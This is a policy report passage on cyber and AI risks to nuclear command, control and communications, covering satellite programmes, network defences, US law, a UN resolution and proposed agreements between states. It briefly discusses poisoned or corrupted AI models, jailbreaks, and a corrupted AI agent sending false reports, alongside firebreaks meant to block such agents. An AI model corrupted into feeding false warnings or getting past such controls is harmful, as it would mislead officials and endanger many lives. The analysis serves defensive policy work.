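In the severe attack, the network is least likely to fail completely with the software on three of its five routes. Installing it on all five more than doubles that risk. These numbers are invented, and the best arrangement depends on them. If the chance of a shared flaw were below about 0.001, installing the software on all five routes would be safest in this attack. Above that, it is safer to leave at least one route without it, and the advantage grows as the chance of a shared flaw rises.

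An attacker makes the problem worse, because a random flaw might appear on a quiet day when engineers have time to fix it, but an intruder who has found one can wait to use it until an order is being sent. The 0.01 then stands for the probability that an enemy has a working exploit, which the defenders cannot measure.

Buying different software for each route helps, though less than one might expect. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence decision. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI models when 15 of 18 leading models failed the same question.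 A route that uses no AI is a better backup than one that uses another company's AI.

### The American replacement programmes in 2026

The United States is replacing most of its satellites and aircraft for nuclear command, but much of the new equipment is late, so the older systems have to keep working until it arrives.

| Job | Present system | Replacement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected communications | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) | In development, to replace AEHF by the 2030s |
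| Infrared warning | Six SBIRS satellites | Next-Gen OPIR, with two satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two in polar orbit | First launch planned for 2026 after a delay, polar launches for 2028 |
| Infrared warning and tracking from medium orbit | None | A first group of 12 satellites | First launch now due in May 2027 |
| Processing of warning data | Older ground systems | FORGE | In development |
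| Airborne radio link to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | In design, expected in the late 2020s |
| Airborne command centre for leaders | E-4B | E-4C | Expected in the mid to late 2030s |

The Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two ESS satellites in July 2025. Hays describes ESS as a modular design meant to accept AI later for tasks such as managing links and detecting anomalies. If the same AI also managed the other routes, it could become the shared flaw in the calculation above.

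The programme has also changed how its contractors work. Bennet (2026), in *Space Systems Command Official Highlights Project Enigma's Benefits to Strategic SATCOM Advancement*, describes a cloud platform that connects companies' development systems directly to a government one at the highest classification level. The platform replaces slow physical transfers of data, and a programme official says it has sped up the work. It also gives the government one place to watch for intruders, but an intruder who got into it might reach several companies' work, which was harder when people carried the files.

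*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September, while still preparing to field their successors. These satellites were an old backup for infrared warning, from a series that began in 1970, so the loss of coverage is probably small. But their design differed from that of SBIRS, so a flaw common to the SBIRS satellites would now matter more.

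The successor programmes are behind schedule. GAO had long warned that the first Next-Gen OPIR launch would be at least a year late, and in June 2025 the launch moved to 2026, as Albon reported in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the medium-orbit programme's first launch eight months later than planned, because of parts shortages, slow purchasing and trouble fitting components together. The second group of six satellites is due in February 2028.

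GAO also criticises the Space Force for ordering the next generation of these satellites two years before the first generation could fly. Engineers will have little chance to learn from the first generation in orbit, so both could have the same design mistake. Having more satellites would not protect against that, although it does help against an enemy who shoots them down one at a time.

The same applies to their suppliers. The Pentagon plans to spend about $33 billion over five years on moving to large satellite networks. EconoTimes' *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon has no coordinated way to manage the supply risks. If each programme checks only its own purchases, nobody may notice that several depend on one factory.

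FORGE, the ground system, deserves as much attention as the satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists it as the third part of Next-Gen OPIR, alongside the two groups of satellites. Hays writes that such ground systems are becoming more complex and doing more of the work of combining networks. In 2022 Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space purchasing, said that ground systems should arrive before the satellites or with them, since a satellite is of little use if nobody can process its data. An enemy who corrupted a shared ground system could affect every satellite that sends data to it, without attacking the satellites themselves.

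### Protecting the network from intruders

Extra communication routes give little protection against an intruder who can move between them. Engineers have proposed several protective measures, but each brings a new weakness, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside nuclear command.

One proposal, known as zero trust, is to stop trusting people and devices just because they are already inside the network. Instead, the system checks who they are and what they may do each time they ask for something. The Pentagon adopted this approach in 2022 and aimed to reach a basic level by the end of fiscal year 2027. It should limit the damage from stolen passwords, which have been a common way into American weapon systems. Little published research measures how much it helps against a skilled state.

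A central checking service becomes a target. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read American officials' email. A mistake can also lock users out, as when Microsoft wrongly removed a signing key in March 2021 and customers around the world could not log in to its services for hours. A missile crew that lost contact with the central service would still need to operate, so some of the checks have to run locally.

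New encryption methods should protect messages from future quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for such methods in 2024, after researchers had spent years trying to break the candidates. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. Because methods this new may have other undiscovered weaknesses, some designers combine them with an older one so that an attacker has to break both.

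The new digital signatures are also much longer, so they take longer to send over slow links. The version the NSA requires for National Security Systems is 4,627 bytes. At 75 bits per second, it would take more than eight minutes to send, compared with about seven seconds for the older 512-bit type. A missile attack may not leave that much time, so launch orders are better protected by codes or keys that the sender and receiver already share, which need only a short tag.

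Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the program does what its specification says. In 2009, a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A Pentagon research programme later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Testers who started with control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer could not break into the flight controls.

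This is some of the best evidence for any of these measures, because the attackers already had access to part of the system and still failed. But a proof covers only what the specification describes. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let one program read another's secrets even if the software had no mistakes. Verification suits small, stable programs, such as the one that checks an order's code. A neural network that recognises missiles has no complete specification to prove it against, because nobody can write down exactly what every missile launch looks like.

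Manual fallback means people can do the job without the computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the utilities' control systems. The companies sent workers to switch the equipment back on by hand and restored power within about six hours. That would be far too long for a launch order, and manual skills fade without practice. An enemy might also force a crew to use the manual procedure because it has weaker checks. Messages sent manually have to be as hard to forge as those sent the normal way, and crews have to practise the procedure under time limits.

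AI that detects intruders could watch far more network traffic than people can. No public test shows how well it works on a nuclear network, and the British official Dave Chismon doubts that automated defences are mature enough to rely on. A detector needs wide access to be useful, and its owner will want it on every route, so a single fault in it could disable them all. In July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike accidentally sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Updating one route at a time, with a wait between updates, would reduce this risk but leave some routes without the newest protection for longer.

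Software that reroutes traffic around damage has a longer record. Horowitz and colleagues thought automation could help deliver orders promptly over damaged links. Guerrero describes mobile networks in which every radio can relay messages for the others, so the network reconnects itself when some radios are lost. Pentagon tests found that such radios had short range, used a lot of power and needed more network management than might be practical in the field.

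Systems designed to recover automatically can also spread a fault, as AT&T discovered on 15 January 1990. One of its telephone switches in New York reset itself, and when it came back, its messages triggered a software flaw in neighbouring switches. They reset in turn, and the fault spread to 114 switches. Tens of millions of calls failed over about nine hours.

AI routing is also less useful for launch orders than for sensor data and video calls. An order is short enough to send over every route at once, as American staff already do, so nobody has to predict which routes will survive. The data and calls are too large to copy everywhere, so the choice of route matters more for them. A cautious design could let AI manage this larger traffic, without the power to switch off any route, while a fixed rule sends every order over all available routes.

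### Should commercial satellites carry nuclear messages?

Companies already carry some of this traffic. Cortino and Murphy write that the American network uses both government and commercial infrastructure, and Guerrero notes that its wired part resembles an ordinary long-distance telephone service. The newer question is whether to rely on large commercial satellite constellations or on military ones that use the same technology.

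The Space Force is already buying such networks for general military use. In May 2026, it awarded SpaceX nearly $2.3 billion for the backbone of its Space Data Network (Wolfe, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*, 2026). In August, it gave contracts to five manufacturers to make the network more diverse (Holmes, *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*, 2026). It is unclear whether nuclear messages will ever use the network.

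Supporters of large constellations point to the small number of satellites that nuclear forces depend on now. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, called the SBIRS missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". An enemy would have to destroy hundreds of small satellites to have the same effect on a large constellation, and a company that launches every week can replace losses quickly. Because crews check the codes on orders, the main risk is a lost message rather than a forged one.

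An unreliable commercial link can still improve the odds that a message gets through. In the example with five independent routes, adding a sixth that fails half the time would cut the probability of total failure from 0.032% to 0.016%. But if the same link replaced one of the protected routes to save money, the probability would rise to 0.08%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether commercial satellites would be added to the protected routes or replace some of them.

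Critics have good evidence that a large constellation can fail all at once. SpaceX's Starlink had thousands of satellites in orbit when its service went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, an outage the company blamed on software in its core network. A nuclear explosion in space could do more damage. Starfish Prime, an American test in 1962, left radiation that damaged or disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Hays mentions concern that Russia may put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Most commercial satellites lack the radiation protection that military planners require for nuclear war.

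Private ownership raises a political problem as well. In 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A government can write stricter terms into a contract, but it would have to be sure of them before a war. If commercial satellites carried nuclear messages, it would also be harder for an enemy to attack ordinary military traffic without seeming to attack nuclear command, which is the danger Acton describes. AEHF already poses this danger to some extent, because in practice it mostly carries conventional messages.

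Certification may be the hardest obstacle. Before a system can serve nuclear command, officials must establish that it will do exactly what they intend, even under attack. Hays writes that this process suits a closed system in which the government controls every part. Commercial operators constantly change their software and satellites, so a certification could soon be out of date. He warns that the military is deploying new networks faster than it can answer these questions.

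The same difficulty applies to warnings. A report from SBIRS, which is certified, might be enough by itself to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight officials should give to less reliable data from uncertified satellites. Officials could use such data to draw attention to an event without counting it as independent confirmation.

Even satellites that only use commercial technology need careful checking. GAO reviewed one such programme, which will provide jam-resistant links for conventional forces. The Space Force planned to order the first four satellites in April 2026 but not to start completing its supply-chain risk work until July. On present evidence, commercial networks are worth having as an extra route for nuclear messages, as long as the military keeps every protected route it would have kept without them.

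### Independent reviews of the whole system

Engineers usually test one component at a time, so they can miss a flaw that several components share. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular "fail-safe reviews". These are comprehensive, independent checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

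The former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led an early US review of this kind at the start of the 1990s. According to Bruce Blair, a Pentagon review in the same decade found the back door into the Navy's submarine radio. If he was right, years of routine operation had failed to reveal a way to send a false order.

In December 2021, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2022 to order a new review of the safety, security and reliability of the country's nuclear weapons, command system and warning system. The United States has completed the review but has not published the findings. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the review was or whether officials have fixed the problems it found. Most of the AI tools now under discussion did not exist when Congress ordered the review.

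In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews that include AI. It argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that human judgment remains central, but that neither assumption is safe now. AI also differs from older nuclear technology in that private companies develop most of it for other customers. The people who build the leading models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models.

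The proposal covers intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations as well as the command system, which makes sense because AI is already in use there. But a review every few years would miss important changes, because a supplier can replace a model several times between reviews and each version may have different faults. Reviewers would need a current, shared list of every place where AI affects a warning or an order, and the power to reopen a review when a model changes. The list would also help them find supposedly separate routes that depend on the same model or supplier.

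### A crisis line between governments

A government may also need to ask a rival about an ambiguous warning, and backup routes to its own forces do not help with that. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages passed between them. Many other pairs of nuclear-armed states have weaker links or none, and an attack that damaged ordinary communications could also cut the weaker links.

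The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, proposes a system called CATALINK to fill this gap. Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, describes it as a resilient global communications system meant to prevent conflicts from starting or growing. The institute's earlier papers describe a small, simple device that leaders could use to exchange text messages. A mesh of radios and other links would carry the messages even without the internet. The designers want to publish the hardware and software so that each government can check them for back doors instead of trusting a rival's equipment.

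A simple device has fewer parts to attack than a smartphone or a video system. Short texts need little data, so they could use slow links that survive jamming. Digital signatures would help a leader tell a real message from a fake one, which is much harder with a voice. If Russian officers had been able to ask Norway about its rocket in 1995, they might have settled the question in a minute or two.

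No group of nuclear-armed states has adopted CATALINK, and nobody has tested it in a crisis. If every government used the same design, one flaw could cut them all off at once, so they would still need their existing hotlines. A working line also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

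## What have governments required or agreed?

Governments have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but have agreed on very little about attacks on the information and links that person relies on. American law requires the Pentagon to protect its AI from poisoned data and tampering, though few of the rules are specific to NC3. The closest international commitments on interference date from the Cold War and apply only to Washington and Moscow.

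### What American law requires

| Provision | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cyber assessment of NC3, from a 2017 law | Binding and specific to NC3 | Whether NC3 could keep working through a cyberattack |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy | AI's effect on nuclear safeguards, including the checks on orders |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 of the act for fiscal 2026 | Binding for Pentagon AI in general | Data poisoning, tampering and unauthorised access |
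| Section 1533 of the same act | Binding for the Pentagon's "major" AI systems | A common way to assess AI models |
| Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law on 8 December 2026 | A ban on AI launch decisions, and a record of AI failures |

Section 1638 is the only one of the enacted provisions written about AI in nuclear weapons. Congress named three safeguards that AI should not compromise: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. Validation covers the code checks that stop a forged order. Congress also warned that AI tools must not make it easier to compromise the country's most important strategic assets, but the policy statement does not mention false sensor data or jammed links.

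AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion that creates no legal duty. The section's policy statement carries more weight because the president signed it into law. But it uses the word "should" and sets no test, deadline or penalty, so an official who ignored it would go against national policy without breaking a specific rule. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, presents it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications, two of the places where an attacker could do most harm.

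The 2026 act is stricter about security but less specific about nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI used in the Pentagon. The policy must cover counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another section bars the defence secretary from closing certain red teams, which make authorised attacks to test security, without first certifying the decision to Congress. A third requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, because an attacker can use a stolen model to practise attacks.

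Section 1513 extends security requirements to the companies that build or host the Pentagon's AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the department must weigh these requirements against how much they would slow AI down. They doubt security will get much weight, because Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January included the line "speed wins". In June, a presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

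Section 1533 has a gap that could matter for nuclear warning, because it counts an AI system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A tool that sorts missile warnings for a few crews might have fewer users, even if its mistakes would be serious. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess smaller systems. Even for major systems, the assessment method is not due until June 2027 and the assessments are not due until January 2028.

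The older requirement for an annual NC3 assessment has no such threshold. The heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must jointly assess whether the system could keep working during an attack by Russia, China or another adversary. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessments cover AI models that are corrupted or given misleading inputs, as well as ordinary intrusions.

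The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft would also set up a record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and have the Pentagon's testing office check AI and autonomous systems against "adaptive adversaries". That is the right kind of test for a model that an enemy can study, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

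A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Its text classes any use of AI relating to NC3 as a "high-consequence" application (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), which would cover warning and communications as well as the launch decision.

None of this was law on 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the annual defence bill. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differ. The launch ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the final text that Congress passes and the president signs.

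### The United Nations resolution

The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command for the first time in 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), it demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3 until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI in these systems will not independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. The resolution does not bind states.

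The Assembly dealt with cyber risk only in the preamble, where it listed "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses of AI that could produce misleading outputs and lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. In the four numbered paragraphs that follow, it did not ask states to protect their data, secure their links or refrain from interfering with other countries' systems.

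The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, India and Pakistan, therefore voted against it.

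The foundation, an Indian research institute, thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might restrict their strategy. This is its own interpretation, and it does not explain the abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an official American reason for voting against a broader resolution on military AI. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, objected that the broader text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

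The scope of the resolution may help explain the votes of Britain, France and the United States. The Assembly asked for human control over whole command and communication systems and for published policies, in a resolution that also calls disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. Opposition to human control is a less likely reason for their votes, since all three states already promise such control.

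The broader resolution provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 and a summary for that autumn's Assembly. Neither resolution has yet led the nuclear powers to a formal agreement. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to ruling it out.

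### What the nuclear powers have said

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement that doesn't define its terms or provide any way to verify compliance. The UN General Assembly took note of it a year later and urged other states to make similar declarations. By late 2026 the United States and China had not developed it into a formal agreement.

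The presidents' Lima promise and Section 1638, which Congress wrote, match on the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only Section 1638 also covers the validation of orders. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy.

Britain and France have promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Like General Cotton's pledge for the United States, their promise also covers warning and advice. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that human judgment and oversight are essential in military AI, and set out five principles, including reliability and security. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 soon, but argues against "doctrinal rigidity" while the country's rivals change.

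Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, review it about every five years, and their 2026 conference was an opportunity to agree on something firmer. Perry World House reports that the conference ended without consensus, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Any agreement would have had limited reach, because India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

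New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check compliance.

### Why human control leaves the data exposed

A government could fully keep a promise of human control and still fall victim to spoofing, data manipulation and jamming. The promise covers only who makes the decision, while spoofing and data manipulation can change what that person believes, and jamming can keep the decision from reaching anyone.

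Human control over nuclear decisions, which the United States and China promised in Lima, does not prevent failures caused by false warning data or blocked orders. Suppose an intruder adds 200 false missiles to the tracks at a warning centre. Officers review the tracks, advisers confirm them to the president, and the president personally orders a response. Or suppose the president correctly rejects a false alarm and orders bombers to stand down, but jamming blocks the message. A ban on AI launches would not prevent that failure.

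The broader promises from Britain, France and the United States could help more, because they require a person at the earlier steps too. But as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest, that person also needs a source of information that the attacker has not reached. None of the three governments has publicly promised to provide such a source at every step. A pledge never to count AI output as independent confirmation of a warning would be more useful. Any nuclear-armed state could adopt that rule on its own, though other countries could not check whether its crews followed it.

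### Could nuclear states promise not to hack each other?

In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, Russia, China and others agree to keep out of one another's nuclear command systems. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a partial precedent. It barred their forces, when operating near each other in peacetime, from interfering with command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. The agreement dealt with dangerous encounters between ships, aircraft and troops, but it defined interference to include hampering the signals used to control them.

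Verification is the most obvious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but no government would let foreigners search its intelligence agencies' computers for hacking tools. The more realistic method is for each side to search its own networks. If a defender has a 20% chance of finding a hidden intruder in any given year, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding one within five years is

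1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The 20% figure is invented, and a very skilled intruder might stay hidden for much longer. Still, an attacker who must stay inside for years runs a growing risk of being caught. The defender would then have to work out who was responsible, and might not want to announce the discovery because that would reveal what its monitoring can detect.

A promise not to jam early-warning radars or nuclear communication links in peacetime would be easier to enforce than a promise not to alter data, because operators usually notice jamming and can locate the transmitter using several receivers. However, altered data is probably the greater danger.

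Governments would also have to decide which systems the promise protects. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, including civilian ones, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A list of NC3 computers and links would be much more sensitive, because a rival could use it to find targets. A vaguer promise to protect "nuclear command" would avoid the need for a list, but a state that hacked a satellite used by both nuclear and conventional forces could say it had meant to attack only the conventional side.

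The hardest problem may be that spying is valuable, since it could locate a rival's mobile missiles. A promise that banned only sabotage would still allow spying, but a defender who found malicious software could not be sure whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would have to give up one of their most valuable targets, and any state that plans to disarm its enemy would lose a wartime option.

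In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. The results give some idea of how a ban on entering NC3 systems might work. The security company FireEye reported fewer intrusions by Chinese groups afterwards, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It did not cover ordinary espionage, so it restricted both governments less than an NC3 ban would.

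A narrow promise not to disrupt or alter NC3 seems worth making even though nobody could verify it properly. It would give each government a reason to require senior approval before its hackers targeted a rival's nuclear systems. But no military should weaken its defences because of such a promise.

### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Separating nuclear from conventional communications would reduce the danger, described by Acton, that an attack on a shared system looks like preparation for nuclear war. A state could begin separating them without waiting for its rivals to agree. The United States is already doing some of this by replacing its AEHF satellites with one group for nuclear forces and separate jam-resistant satellites for conventional forces.

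Separation is much harder for missile warning. An infrared satellite detects the heat of any large missile, whatever the missile is carrying, and conventional forces under missile attack need that information too. Building a second set of satellites for them would cost billions of dollars, and commanders would still want data from both. The Pentagon's project to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces also works against separation. Hays writes that new NC3 must fit with that project, although he wants nuclear safety to come first.

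A rival could not easily verify the separation. Encryption hides what kind of traffic a satellite carries, and a government might move conventional traffic onto the nuclear satellites in an emergency. Separation would also make the nuclear satellites easier to identify, which would help an enemy whether it wanted to avoid them or destroy them.

Putting nuclear traffic on a separate network would not remove the incentive to spy on it. That network would contain more of what a foreign intelligence service wants, and its owner would have fewer innocent explanations for an intruder found inside. Separation therefore protects NC3 better against accidental attacks than against deliberate intrusions.

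### Telling a rival about an incident

Incident notification requires less of governments, and it has the best precedent. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement's wording is broad enough to cover jamming, spoofing and hacking, although its drafters almost certainly did not have AI in mind. China and the other nuclear powers are not parties to it.

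In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which normally exchange treaty notices, for urgent questions about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

Verification matters less for incident reporting than for a ban. Nobody can prove that a state reports every incident, but even one truthful report may prevent a mistake. If a government told its rival, "We have lost contact with a radar and are investigating", the rival would be less likely to misread the alert that followed. The rival could also deny involvement, offer information about a third party, or at least avoid actions that would look like the next stage of an attack.

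Dual-use systems make it harder to decide what to report. Militaries experience jamming and attempted intrusions constantly, and reporting every one would make the important notices easy to miss. The 1971 agreement limits notification to incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, but an official may not know until later whether an incident meets that test. A shared list of examples would help. It could include the unexplained loss of a warning satellite or false tracks on an early-warning display.

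Secrecy is the main obstacle to reporting intrusions to other governments. An intruder who saw such a report would learn that the defender had noticed, and perhaps which method of entry to abandon, while every other recipient would learn that the system is vulnerable. Governments could reveal less by reporting only the effect, such as a sensor outage, and not how they found the cause. The incident record in the Senate's draft would be internal to the Pentagon, but it could give officials practice at recognising events that a foreign government should hear about.

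### Proposals from late 2026

The newest proposals respond to weaknesses in existing promises. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep effective human control. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

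Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a corrupted AI agent from sending a command, but it would not stop the agent from giving a person a false report unless it also blocked reports that lacked support from a separate sensor. Governments would have to trust each other's descriptions of the software, since showing the code to a rival might reveal how to defeat it. A faulty firebreak could also block a proper order.

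Another of Kimball's ideas, that nuclear states should move away from plans for prompt retaliation, may do more against interference, although it is not mainly about AI. If a president did not have to respond before the missiles landed, officers would have time to compare sensors, repair a link or call the other government. A false warning would then be less useful to an attacker, whether it came from a spoofed signal, an edited file or a poisoned model. But a country that waited could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, so the change suits states with submarines and command links that they expect to survive. Rivals could observe some parts of the change, such as bombers kept off alert, but not a president's private instructions.

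Perry World House has started a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing might both accept. It acknowledges that rapid technical change, the involvement of private companies and the wish to keep options open make agreement harder, but thinks these obstacles are often overstated. Militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies release it, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. This argument is persuasive for equipment that needs nuclear certification but less so for hacking, because an attacker does not have to wait for the defender to adopt anything, and AI's ability to break into networks changed greatly between April and December 2026.

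The centre's point about private companies is more promising. Because much of the technology is commercial, some methods for testing it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. For example, two governments might agree that each will test its warning models against falsified data from one sensor before using them, without having to exchange the models or the results. Neither could confirm that the other had run the tests, but each would have its own reasons to run them, because a state that skipped them would be the first to suffer from a false warning.
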